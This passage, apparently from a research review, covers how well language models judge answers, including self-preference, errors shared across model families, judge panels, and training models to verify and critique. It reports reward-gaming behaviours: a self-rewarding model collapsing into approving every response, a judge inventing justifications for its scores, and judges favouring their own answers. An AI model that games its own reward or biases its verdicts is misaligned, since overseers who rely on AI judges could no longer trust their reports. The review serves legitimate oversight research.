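As in West and colleagues' study, how well the models judged depended on which wrong answers they were shown. When Davidson and colleagues asked whether a song had held a certain place in the American charts in a given week, the models were worse at rejecting the song that held that place the week before or after than a random song from the top ten. In the experiments with invented facts, models that had learned a new answer to an old question gave the new answer but still accepted the old one as well. More time to reason did not make the models much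 better judges overall. It made OpenAI's models more willing to accept statements, whether true or false, and Gemini 3 less willing.

### Knowing how to check but not doing it

*Solving Versus Verifying* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) tested six models on 91 American tax cases and 108 faulty versions of them. Each faulty version had an added sentence that contradicted one of the facts. For example, a couple might file both jointly and separately in the same year. The models had to calculate the tax, or return a blank if the facts did not determine it.

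Four of the models came within 10 per cent of the true figure on at least 89 per cent of the original cases. On the contradictory cases, they returned a blank at most 15 per cent of the time, and 63 to 76 per cent of the time they gave the answer to the original case, as if the new sentence weren't there. When asked to check the facts instead of calculating the tax, the same models flagged 75 to 83 per cent of the contradictions. They wrongly flagged no more than 5.5 per cent of the original cases as contradictory.

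A model's skill at solving the cases was a poor predictor of its skill at checking them. GPT-5 mini calculated the tax correctly in 97 per cent of the original cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 18 per cent, yet each flagged 77 per cent of the contradictions. The gap in solving scores overstates the difference in skill, because the models had to reply with a single number and Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran without step-by-step reasoning. The checking task also differs a little from judging an answer, because the fault is in the question. But the study clearly shows that a model can have the skill to notice a problem and not use it unless asked. For the four strong solvers, blanking the answer whenever the check found a contradiction cut the share of faulty cases answered as normal to between 11 and 15 per cent.

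A capable model can also judge badly by keeping its verdicts when the rules change. Developers use models to decide whether a user's request breaks a written safety policy. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) changed the policy to test whether 13 judges would adjust their verdicts. One new version treated any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sex as unsafe. Another treated even neutral information on a sensitive topic as unsafe. On requests in four languages, the judges changed about 5 per cent of their verdicts, although the new policies required changing more than 15 per cent.

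The judges seem to have understood the rules. They made more than twice as many of the expected changes when Alloula and colleagues removed every mention of safety and asked them to sort the same requests into "Category 1" and "Category 2". Before that, the judges had apparently been applying the idea of safety they learned in training instead of the policy they were given. More knowledge or better reasoning would not necessarily correct this.

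Alloula and colleagues also compared the judging accuracy of the ten general-purpose models with their scores on standard tests, and concluded that a model's capabilities do not indicate how well it judges. Their figures only partly support this. Scores on knowledge tests had average correlations of 0.62 and 0.68 with judging accuracy on two sets of requests. With ten models, a correlation of 0.62 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0 to 0.9, so the study neither establishes a link nor rules out a strong one. Scores for following instructions did not correlate significantly with judging accuracy.

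There were also exceptions. A small model called Tiny Aya had the best score on a Korean knowledge test but was the worst judge of Korean requests. Claude 3.5 Haiku was among the worst judges of the multilingual requests but the best judge of English ones containing recent slang. Models that behaved safely did not always judge safety well either. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored highly for the safety of its own behaviour but was a poor judge of the requests with recent slang.

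### What correlations among models cannot establish

Most of these results are compatible once the different senses of carry-over are separated. Models that solve better usually judge better, at least on questions with definite answers and when the models differ a good deal in ability. A single model also judges somewhat better on the questions it can solve, but it still misjudges many of those and judges many others correctly. Neither finding shows that improving a model's solving would improve its judging.

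Size and general ability influence these comparisons, and the models are also less independent than they look. All the smaller models in Sun and colleagues' study descend from the Qwen2.5 family, so a quirk of that family could appear several times in the results.

Comparing a model with itself across individual questions avoids this problem, but question difficulty becomes a confounder. A model may both solve and judge an easy question well, even if it doesn't use its own solution when judging. Lin and colleagues' partial correlation controls only for whether the judged answer was correct. A better test would keep the question the same and vary whether the judge has a solution. Sun and colleagues did this by supplying the answer, so the judge did not have to find it.

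Correlations also don't reveal errors that all judges share. If every judge in a study accepted an extra 20 per cent of wrong answers, the correlation between solving and judging skill could stay just as high.

Finally, a benchmark can score a judge only where somebody already knows the right verdict, and people most need AI to check work where nobody does. Lin and colleagues also mostly tested strong judges on weaker models' answers. Scalable oversight needs weaker judges to check stronger models' answers, and the results may change with who wrote the answer. Even the newest models in these studies, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3, already have more capable successors, whose mistakes may be harder to spot.

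## Measurements of models judging their own and similar models' work

The judge most readily available to an AI developer is often a copy of the model being judged, or a closely related model. Iterated amplification builds each supervisor partly from copies of the current model, and many developers grade training answers with their own models. Outside evaluators also draw on a small pool of judges. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) cites a review which found that medical AI benchmarks use OpenAI's models as judges more than any others.

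Related models may make the same mistakes. A judge that checks answers by solving the problems itself will accept every answer if it repeats all of the solver's mistakes. Several studies have measured how close real models come to doing this.

### Strong solvers as judges of their own answers

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Jack Lu and colleagues tested 37 open models, with between half a billion and 72 billion parameters, on nine benchmarks covering mathematics, Sudoku, logic puzzles, matrix multiplication, common sense and academic knowledge. The main comparison used the 21 models that had been through post-training, the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and reason. They came from four families (Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek). Each model marked answers from itself, its own family and the other families as correct or incorrect.

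| Whose answers the model judged | Judging accuracy of better solvers | Their false-positive rate | Their verifier gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own | Higher | Higher | No higher, and the smallest of the three |
| Its family's | Higher | Higher | Slightly higher |
| Other families' | Higher | Slightly lower | Higher, and the largest of the three |

A more accurate judge can be less useful for filtering answers. Suppose a solver gets 80 answers in 100 right. Judge A accepts 95 per cent of the right answers and 70 per cent of the wrong ones, while judge B accepts 80 and 30 per cent. A gives 82 correct verdicts and B gives 78. But 84 per cent of the answers A accepts are right, compared with 91 per cent for B. Measured against the solver's 80 per cent, the verifier gain is 4 points for A and 11 for B.

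Lu and colleagues tested whether verifier gain matters in practice by having solvers retry each problem, up to ten times, until a judge accepted an answer. Across 144 solver-judge pairs, the improvement tracked the predicted gain, and did so more closely as the number of attempts rose.

Some of the contrast in the table would appear even if models shared no mistakes, because a strong solver's errors are few and subtle, as Song and colleagues noted, whereas the other families' answers include easy mistakes by weak models. Difficulty is a less convincing explanation for the DeepSeek family. Its larger judges tended to accept more wrong answers from the family's other models, even though those models are mostly smaller and weaker. Lu and colleagues also measured how similar the models' written solutions were. Among 108 pairings across families, judges accepted more wrong answers from solvers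 whose solutions resembled their own, and the gain was smaller in those pairings. The DeepSeek models are retrained versions of Qwen models, so some pairings counted as cross-family involved related models, which probably makes the benefit of an unrelated judge look smaller than it is.

Post-training made the Qwen3 models much better at solving problems and at judging answers from other model families, but it also led them to accept a larger share of their own wrong answers and to gain less from judging themselves.

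Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models gain little from judging their own answers because they have already checked them while solving the problem. They searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait". At least one appeared in 96 per cent of Qwen3's solutions and 73 per cent of DeepSeek's, but in only 1 to 2 per cent of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

This would explain both the higher false-positive rate and the small gain. For example, a model might get 60 of 100 answers right and be able to recognise half of its 40 mistakes. If it checks its work only after solving, it accepts the 60 right answers and 20 wrong ones, so 75 per cent of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 15 points. If it finds and fixes those 20 mistakes while solving, it gets 80 answers right, and a later check accepts all 20 remaining errors. The false-positive rate rises from 50 to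 100 per cent and the gain falls from 15 points to zero, even though the model is no worse at judging and its final answers are better.

But the evidence for this explanation is weak. A model can write "wait" without checking anything, and the four families differ in many other ways. A better test would be to stop a reasoning model from checking its work while it solves a problem, then measure whether a later check again improves its answers.

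### Mistakes that models share

The judges in that study marked different sets of wrong answers depending on whose work they were judging. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed this difference by giving six small open models the same wrong answers to questions about medical images. Each judge saw its own errors and the other models' errors, without being told which were which. Even after adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, the paper found that every judge's odds of accepting an error were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the error was its own. A judge that accepts 60 per cent of other models' errors would therefore accept between 78 and 93 per cent of its own.

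Having the model solve the question again without seeing the original answer did not help much. When the first answer was wrong, the second matched it or was compatible with it 79 per cent of the time. The solve-and-compare calculation assumed that two wrong answers would match only 25 per cent of the time.

Unrelated models can share mistakes too. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure how much they do. Two good models often agree simply because both are right, so the measure counts only agreement beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance:

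similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models choose the same option, calculated from the probabilities that each assigns to every option. Chance agreement is the probability that they would choose the same option if they erred independently and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. For two models that are right 80 per cent of the time on questions with four options, chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + (0.2 × 0.2) ÷ 3, or about 65 per cent. If their observed agreement is 80 per cent, their similarity is 0.42. Models that err independently have a similarity of zero.

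Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark written answers by 39 models to 8,707 exam questions. They used multiple-choice versions of the same questions to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. Judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity. Accuracy explained some of this correlation, because accurate models tend to resemble good judges. Controlling for accuracy reduced the correlations to 0.35–0.45 for the four largest judges and 0.60–0.65 for the other five.

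Qwen2.5-72B, one of the largest judges, marked 71 per cent of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct, but only 67 per cent of Llama-3.1-70B's. Yet Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41 per cent on the multiple-choice questions, and Llama-3.1-70B had scored 51 per cent. Mistakes shared by the two Qwen models could explain this even if the judge had no bias towards familiar prose.

More capable models may share more mistakes. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same group. Similarity rose with accuracy, and question difficulty explained little of the rise. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same trend. In one example, a Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, chose the same wrong answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong.

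Faulty answer keys could produce part of this trend. When a key is wrong, good models will tend to give the same correct answer, and the benchmark will count it as a shared mistake. Such cases make up a growing share of apparent errors as models improve.

Adding judges helps little if they all accept the same wrong answers. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analysed eight model judges' verdicts on 11,015 wrong answers to competition mathematics problems. A third of these answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. The judges accepted about 51 per cent of the wrong answers on average, so if they had erred independently, only about 15 per cent would have had six or more acceptances. The answers came from repeated attempts at 500 problems, so many were probably versions of the same mistake, but a developer faces the same situation when it draws many answers from one model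 and uses judges to select among them.

### Do models favour their own answers?

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own work more than the work's quality justifies. It is hard to measure because a good model's answers may actually be better, and a judge that cannot solve a question may pick its own wrong answer without favouritism.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, focus on the second problem. They first have a judge compare its own wrong or inferior answer with a better one, and record the probability that it votes for its own. They then replace its answer with another model's wrong or inferior answer to the same question and measure again. They count only the difference between the two probabilities as self-preference. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the probability that Qwen2.5-72B voted for a wrong answer was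 62 per cent when the answer was its own and about 43 per cent when it was another model's, a self-preference of 19 points. On a set of mathematics problems, the figures for Llama-3.1-70B were 28 and 30 per cent, so it showed no self-preference.

Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to the methods of four earlier studies, in 37,448 comparisons. On average, only 10.4 per cent of the measured self-preference remained, and about half of the individual results were still statistically significant. Some effects were still large. On MMLU, the remaining preference rose steadily with size among the Qwen2.5 models, from 3 points for the smallest to 19 for the largest, although the largest had only 50 wrong answers to test.

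Besides correcting for uncertainty, the control can hide a judge's tendency to accept familiar errors, because the substitute answers may come from related models or contain the same mistake. This is reasonable when testing whether a model favours itself in particular. For supervision, the uncorrected figure matters more, because accepting a wrong answer does the same harm whether the judge favoured it or could not tell it was wrong.

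*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead compares answers of about equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 everyday requests, and two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored the answers out of ten. Each of the twenty then chose between its own answer and another scored within a quarter of a point of it. Yang and colleagues showed every pair in both orders and counted a win only if the judge chose its own answer both times. They then subtracted from this win rate the rate at which the judge chose a designated answer both times when neither answer was its own.

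Eight of the twenty models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer 74 per cent of the time against a baseline of 43 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19 per cent of the time against a baseline of 42 per cent. Seven of the models failed a basic test of picking the clearly better answer, and some of those did no better than chance. The thirteen that passed were also split, with six clearly favouring their own answers, four clearly favouring others' and three roughly neutral.

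The baseline corrects for judges that pick whichever answer comes first. It seems unlikely to remove general preferences for a style, although Yang and colleagues say it does. The designated answer is no more likely than its rival to have the style the judge likes, so a model that writes and prefers long answers would still appear to favour itself. The method also depends on the two scoring models, so if Claude Sonnet 4.5 is right that its rivals' answers were better, its apparent bias is good judgement.

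Ansari and colleagues compared how different judges ranked the same answers, which avoids having to match answers. Eight recent models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each model ranked all eight answers without knowing which model wrote them. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average. The effect ranged from 0.32 places for the smaller Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Revealing the models' names reduced the effect slightly, so it does not depend on labels. However, the other models' rankings are not a gold standard, and the planned check by doctors was incomplete.

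Judges favored a sibling model's answers almost as much as their own. On average, the two judges in a family ranked their family's answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues note that this figure includes each model's ranking of its own work. But if both figures are simple averages, they imply a preference of about 1.4 places for a model's own answers and 1.2 for its sibling's, compared with judges from other families.

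Not every study finds that models prefer their own work. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports no significant self-preference across ten judges after allowing for differences in quality, though the judges varied considerably. The size and direction of the bias depend on the judge and the method, so no single correction will work for every model, and a developer has to test the particular judge it plans to use.

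### Choosing a judge or a panel

A more capable judge is the worse choice when it is related to the solver and is more accurate mainly because it accepts more correct answers, as with judge A above. It can also be the worse choice for ranking its own work against other models'. Of the twenty models, LongCat-Flash-Chat was the best at spotting clearly better answers but also favored its own answers most strongly.

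A weak judge from another model family is not a good substitute, though. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) tested six arrangements in which one model reviewed another's work. The reviewers caught between 35 and 58 per cent of factual errors, apparently depending on their ability. A strong judge from another family is usually the best option. A developer choosing between a strong judge from the solver's family and a weaker one from outside it can test both on solver answers whose correctness is already known, then compare the quality of the answers each accepts.

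A panel of judges from several families seems an obvious way to avoid relying on one model's mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measures what such a panel adds by converting n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ into an equivalent number of independent votes:

effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Kohli had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be equivalent to only about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time and its best member 71.8 per cent. On a second set of sentences, the panel was right 77.7 per cent of the time and its best member 84.2 per cent. When all nine agreed, they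 were wrong 9 per cent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong.

A vote can also discard correct answers from a model much better than the rest. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was correct on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best model alone. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time.

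A panel of judges can still help even when its members make similar errors. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judges, made from different models and prompts, to check product descriptions for online shops. Together they were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel still outperformed each of its members. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a judge from another family helped more than adding another prompt. A panel is also useful when there is no reliable way to tell which member is best.

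According to Iyengar, extra votes improve the accepted answers only if they increase the acceptance of right answers by a larger factor than that of wrong ones. On the mathematics problems, going from one vote to a majority of nine raised the acceptance of right answers from 93.1 to 95.5 per cent (a factor of 1.03) and of wrong answers from 50.7 to 53.4 per cent (1.05), and the final results hardly changed. On the GPQA science questions, nine votes increased the acceptance of right answers by 7 per cent and cut that of wrong ones by a quarter. The share of questions with a right final answer rose by 1.2 points when the judges had four candidate answers to choose from and by 4.8 points when they had 64. Voting reinforces the view most judges already hold, so it helps only where most of them can see the mistake.

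A copy of the solver can be a useful judge if it has new evidence. *VeriHarness* (2026) lists several possible sources, such as looking up a disputed claim or comparing attempts that contradict each other. Jin and colleagues tried a version of this with the medical images. When a model's second answer differed from its first, they asked it to name the smallest visible difference between the two, such as whether a shadow is in the left or the right lung. A fresh copy then looked for that feature without seeing either answer. This check overturned 24 per cent of the wrong answers that the model had accepted, but also 12 per cent of the right ones.

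## Experiments that train one skill and test the other

Training experiments can show whether making a model better at solving also makes it better at judging. Comparisons of finished models can't, because those models didn't start out identical. In a training experiment, researchers take copies of one model, train one copy to solve and another to judge, and test both copies on both skills. If the copy trained to solve now judges better than the original model, the training is the likely cause.

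But training can change a model's habits as well as its skill, so a higher judging score may only mean the model has become more lenient.

### Practice at solving and practice at judging

Chen and colleagues ran the experiment in both directions on three sizes of Qwen2.5, using the same mathematics problems throughout. Both kinds of training lasted 1,000 steps and used the same form of reinforcement learning, in which the model makes eight attempts at each task and training makes the better-than-average attempts more likely. Only the rewards differed:

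- **Training to solve.** The model answered a problem, and a simple program rewarded it if the final answer matched the answer key.
- **Training to judge.** The model wrote several answers to each problem, and the program labelled them right or wrong using the same key. The model then read one of its answers, said whether it was right, and earned a reward if its verdict matched the label. It earned nothing for solving.

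For the judging runs, Chen and colleagues balanced right and wrong answers and dropped problems on which every answer was wrong.

They then tested how accurately each model judged solutions by another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and how well it solved problems from six mathematics benchmarks:

| Parameters | Judging before training | Judging after training to solve | Judging after training to judge | Solving after training to solve | Solving after training to judge |
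|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% (+0.4) | 62.3% (+16.7) | 20.2% | 21.7% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% (−4.6) | 65.7% (+5.9) | 28.5% | 29.5% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% (+4.4) | 69.5% (+5.0) | 38.9% | 38.4% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to judge improves solving, but learning to solve does not improve judging. The two smaller models fit this conclusion, but the largest, with 7 billion parameters, doesn't fit it well, because training it to solve improved its judging almost as much as training it to judge. The asymmetry might therefore shrink or disappear in larger models, though three small models are too few to establish a trend. The smallest model also started below the 50 per cent expected by chance, so some of its large gain may come from learning what the judging task required.

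The smallest model may also have gained little solving skill that could carry over. For four of the benchmarks, Chen and colleagues report how often the model's most common answer over repeated attempts was right. Training to solve raised this figure by only about 0.3 points on average, while training to judge raised it by about 2. Single attempts may have improved more, but if the model barely learned to solve, its results are weak evidence on whether solving helps judging.

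Practice at judging may improve solving because a model can judge a mathematics answer by working the problem out again, so rewarding correct verdicts also rewards correct solutions. Chen and colleagues suggest instead that the models learned to notice errors in their own reasoning while solving problems. To test this, they planted mistakes in partly finished solutions to 1,545 problems and had the models continue them. Models trained to judge recovered from the mistakes much more often than models trained to solve, which did only slightly better than untrained ones. Both explanations could be true. If the first matters more, the benefit may not extend to tasks with many good answers, such as writing essays.

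At all three sizes, alternating between the two kinds of training produced better solvers than training only to solve, by 0.9 to 2.5 points.

### Reports from larger systems

Other developers describe a similar asymmetry, though their evidence is less controlled. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* trained an 8-billion-parameter model to solve problems until it stopped improving, but the model became only marginally better at judging its own work. Sun and colleagues' model became worse at judging when they rewarded only its solutions.

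In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe a much larger system that the Chinese company DeepSeek built to write mathematical proofs. They say that models trained to get final answers right often accept proofs with obvious flaws. This is weak evidence against carry-over, because the models had practised only getting final answers right, which is a different skill from writing valid proofs. More relevantly, when they asked their proof writer to produce a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when a separately trained judge could easily find flaws. They give no figures for either observation.

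Meituan's *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a 560-billion-parameter model, makes the same point about reasoning models. It reports that even models that produce good solutions often struggle to tell whether those solutions are correct. When LongCat's progress at solving stalls, Meituan switches it to judging its own recent attempts, which reportedly speeds up learning and makes it a better solver. The report doesn't quantify the benefit, and it is not fully independent support for Chen and colleagues, three of whom work at Meituan.

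DeepSeek and Meituan both train judging as a separate skill. In each round, DeepSeek trains the judge first, then starts the proof writer's training from that judge. This order makes sense if skill at judging carries over to solving, but Shao and colleagues do not measure the effect of the order separately, so the system's success can't confirm that it does.

### When a model's own verdicts are its reward

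Chen and colleagues' models learned to judge using an answer key. For tasks without a key, a developer might let the model reward its own responses. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Soft-SVeRL*, using prompts with several requirements. The model judges each requirement separately. For example, if a prompt asks for a three-item list that includes Paris and leaves out the word "travel", a response that the model thinks meets two of these three requirements earns two-thirds of the full reward.

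Dash and colleagues measured the result with IFEval, an instruction-following test that a program can score exactly. The model's score fell from 73.9 to 55.1 per cent over 400 training steps. They attribute the drop to what they call always-yes collapse, in which the model learns to approve nearly every response, good or bad.

They identify two mechanisms. First, the model has the same blind spots when it judges as when it writes, so it is likely to be overconfident about the kinds of response it tends to write. Second, writing and judging use the same parameters, so training can raise the reward by making the judge more lenient instead of making the responses better. For example, suppose a model meets 60 per cent of requirements, and as a judge it marks as met 90 per cent of those it met and 30 per cent of those it missed. Its average reward is 0.66. Learning to meet 70 per cent of requirements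 would raise that to 0.72, but so would marking 45 per cent of the missed requirements as met, and the reward does not favour the first change over the second. Marking every requirement as met would raise the reward to 1 without improving the responses.

Another of their experiments helps to separate the two mechanisms. They used a fixed copy of the original model as the judge, which had the same blind spots but could not become more lenient during training. After 200 steps, the model being trained scored 73.8 per cent, almost the same as at the start. This suggests that the shared blind spots prevented progress, and that the collapse in the other run came mainly from letting the judge change. However, the run that collapsed was twice as long.

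To prevent the collapse, Dash and colleagues also trained the model on judging examples with known labels and on its own recent responses, averaged eight verdicts on each requirement, and penalised some approvals of responses that had failed overall. With these changes, the score rose to 77.0 per cent after 100 steps. A larger, separate judge raised it to 84.0 per cent after 200 steps. So a model can learn a little from its own verdicts if something outside them keeps its judging accurate, but it can learn much more from a better judge.

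### From noticing a flaw to explaining it

All these experiments score verdicts, but a model could conceivably learn to judge without learning to critique.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, devised a way to measure this at OpenAI. They trained models to summarise some aspect of a text, to say whether a summary had flaws, and to write critiques. They then compared the quality of three kinds of summary:

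1. An ordinary summary, which measures what the model can generate.
2. The better of two summaries according to the model's own yes-or-no judgement of flaws, which measures what it can discriminate.
3. The better of two summaries according to how serious a person found the flaws in the model's critiques, which measures what it can articulate.

Both ways of choosing usually beat an ordinary summary. But choosing by the model's judgement worked better than choosing by its critiques, and the difference stayed roughly constant as models got larger. The models seemed to detect some flaws without being able to describe them, like the doctors and taxonomists in Polanyi's examples. Saunders and colleagues note that a model's judgement might instead reflect the writing style of someone whose summaries are often flawed, rather than any particular flaw. The same pattern appeared in a logic puzzle, but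 critiques were the better guide in addition and reading comprehension.

The critiques still helped people. When a summary contained a flaw that its writer had planted, annotators who saw the model's critiques found it 45 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for those who didn't. A year later, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Critique Ability of Large Language Models*, reported that only large models did noticeably better than chance at deciding whether an answer was flawed, and that models had particular trouble judging their own answers. The models wrote an analysis before each verdict, but only the verdict counted towards the score.

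Saunders and colleagues trained each model on all the skills together, so they could not show how much of its skill at critiquing came from learning to summarise. OpenAI's later code critic, CriticGPT, allows a better comparison. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) started CriticGPT and ChatGPT from the same model, then trained CriticGPT to critique code and ChatGPT to be a general assistant.

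To train CriticGPT, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code ChatGPT had written and described each one as if they had found it in a review. They then ranked several critiques of the code, which was easier because they knew what a good critique should mention. These rankings were used to train a reward model, which was then used to train the critic. Critics trained without the planted bugs were much worse.

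When code written by ChatGPT contained naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to other contractors' critiques 63 per cent of the time. The human critics had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code, but McAleese and colleagues stress that these critics were not the best reviewers available.

General ability carried over to critiquing to some extent. ChatGPT, without special training, caught more planted bugs than the contractors did, and larger models missed fewer. But McAleese and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 30 times as much computing power in its initial training to match CriticGPT on planted bugs through scale alone. On natural bugs, CriticGPT found more real problems and made fewer false claims than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training, so its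 advantage came from what it had practised and extended beyond the kind of bug it had trained on.

CriticGPT reported nonexistent bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did, though less often than ChatGPT. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT wrote more thorough critiques than contractors working alone, and reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the model did alone.

### What later critics achieve

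Shao and colleagues faced a related problem when they trained DeepSeek's judge on experts' scores for proofs. The judge could earn the full reward by giving a bad proof the right low score while inventing the reason. They therefore had experts grade the judge's explanations, trained a second model to predict those grades, and included the predicted grades in the judge's reward. The average grade for explanations rose from 0.85 to 0.96 out of 1, while the judge's accuracy in scoring proofs stayed the same. This suggests that critiquing can improve without judging improving, although the grades came from the second model, and the judge had been trained to raise them.

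With this judge's help, the proof writer learned to find and repair flaws in its own proofs. With a lot of computing time, it scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition in which the best human score that year was 90. It also solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

*Self-Trained Verification* shows how to train a critic without grades from experts. One copy of a model sees the correct solution and uses it to explain what is wrong with an attempt. A second copy learns to give the same feedback without seeing the solution. This is distillation in which the teacher's only advantage is access to the solution. The second copy then critiques a solver's work for up to 20 rounds, and the solver revises it each time.

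The solver in the main experiments was an ordinary copy of the same 8-billion-parameter model. On the hardest science problems, it was right 1.5 per cent of the time alone, 2.1 per cent with an untrained critic and 21.0 per cent with the trained one. A model about 30 times larger, working alone, was right 8.0 per cent of the time. On mathematics, a critic half the solver's size did almost as well after the same training.

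Rewarding the critic only for correct verdicts helped very little. To find out what the explanations added, the researchers gave the solver perfect verdicts and varied only the feedback. On hard mathematics problems, an untrained critic's feedback raised final accuracy by 5.2 points compared with saying only that the solution appeared to be wrong, and the trained critic's feedback added another 3.2 points. Explaining the error evidently helps a solver more than only reporting that there is one.

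### Does learning to critique improve solving?

Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, tested this on three models with about 7 billion parameters. They collected 50,000 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, with answers of mixed quality, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o critique each answer. One copy of each model learned to write these critiques. Other copies learned to imitate the original answers, answers that GPT-4o had approved, or GPT-4o's own answers. All of them then solved problems from six mathematics benchmarks without writing any critiques:

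| Model | Before training | Best result from imitating answers | After learning to critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 20.3% | 24.0% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.4% | 38.2% | 48.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8% | 50.4% | 57.1% |

The models may have learned mathematics from GPT-4o instead of a general skill at critiquing, since a critique that corrects a mistake often contains part of the solution. But the copies that imitated GPT-4o's answers also learned from GPT-4o, and they did worse in all three cases. Longer training texts don't explain the difference either, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B still scored 55.2 per cent when Wang and colleagues trained it only on short critiques. The training worked even though about a fifth of the 50 critiques they checked by hand contained errors. Models may learn more from a critique because it shows a tempting mistake and why it fails.

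The benchmarks measured only solving, so they can't show whether the models also became better critics. Wang and colleagues had models critique and revise their own answers, which worked consistently worse than answering directly. The models missed real errors and flagged correct solutions as wrong. Learning from critiques evidently improved their solving without making them reliable critics of their own work.

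Practice at using critiques can also improve solving. *Self-Trained Verification* took a solver that had stopped improving under ordinary training and trained it to revise its work after feedback from the trained critic. Its first attempts, before any feedback, rose from 36.7 to 47.7 per cent correct on hard mathematics problems, while further ordinary training brought no gain. Most of the benefit remained when the solver critiqued itself. Across hard and very hard problems together, first attempts rose from 23.7 to 29.8 per cent correct with self-critique, and to 31.2 per cent with the trained critic's feedback. In both cases an answer key decided the reward, so the solver could not earn reward by approving its own mistakes.

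## Experiments in which models train other models

Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write the critiques that their small models learned from, which makes sense if strong models are good teachers. AI developers make the same assumption whenever they train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. If skill at a task carries over to teaching it, models trained by better models should perform better.

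### Two ways to copy a teacher

In the simpler kind of distillation, the student imitates the teacher's answers. In the other kind, it learns from the teacher's probabilities. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. Suppose a training text reads "She poured the tea into a mug". In ordinary pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the student learns to predict "mug", and "cup" counts as no better a guess than "giraffe". A teacher might give "cup" 60 per cent, "mug" 25 per cent and everything else 15 per cent. A student that also learns to match those figures learns that "cup" was a good guess.

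Developers often combine the two targets, using a weight α between 0 and 1:

loss = (1 − α) × (error in predicting the actual text) + α × (distance from the teacher's probabilities)

Training reduces the loss. The distance is the sum, over all tokens, of q × log(q ÷ p), where q is the teacher's probability for a token and p is the student's. It is zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. If α is 0.2, the loss is lowest when the student in the example gives "mug" 85 per cent and "cup" 12 per cent.

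Distillation began as a way to shrink models, so the teacher was normally stronger than the student. One well-known student, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with 40 per cent fewer parameters. *When Better Teachers Don't Make Better Students* (Tuchinda, Pengpun and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of distillation results in which students improved as their teachers did. Developers could reasonably conclude that they should use the strongest teacher available.

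In *Stronger Models are NOT Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning* (2024), Xu and colleagues challenged the assumption that stronger models make better teachers. Tuchinda and colleagues found much the same with models that process images. They paired five teachers with four small students, and the stronger teachers often failed to make the students better at answering questions about pictures.

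### Teachers weaker and stronger than the student

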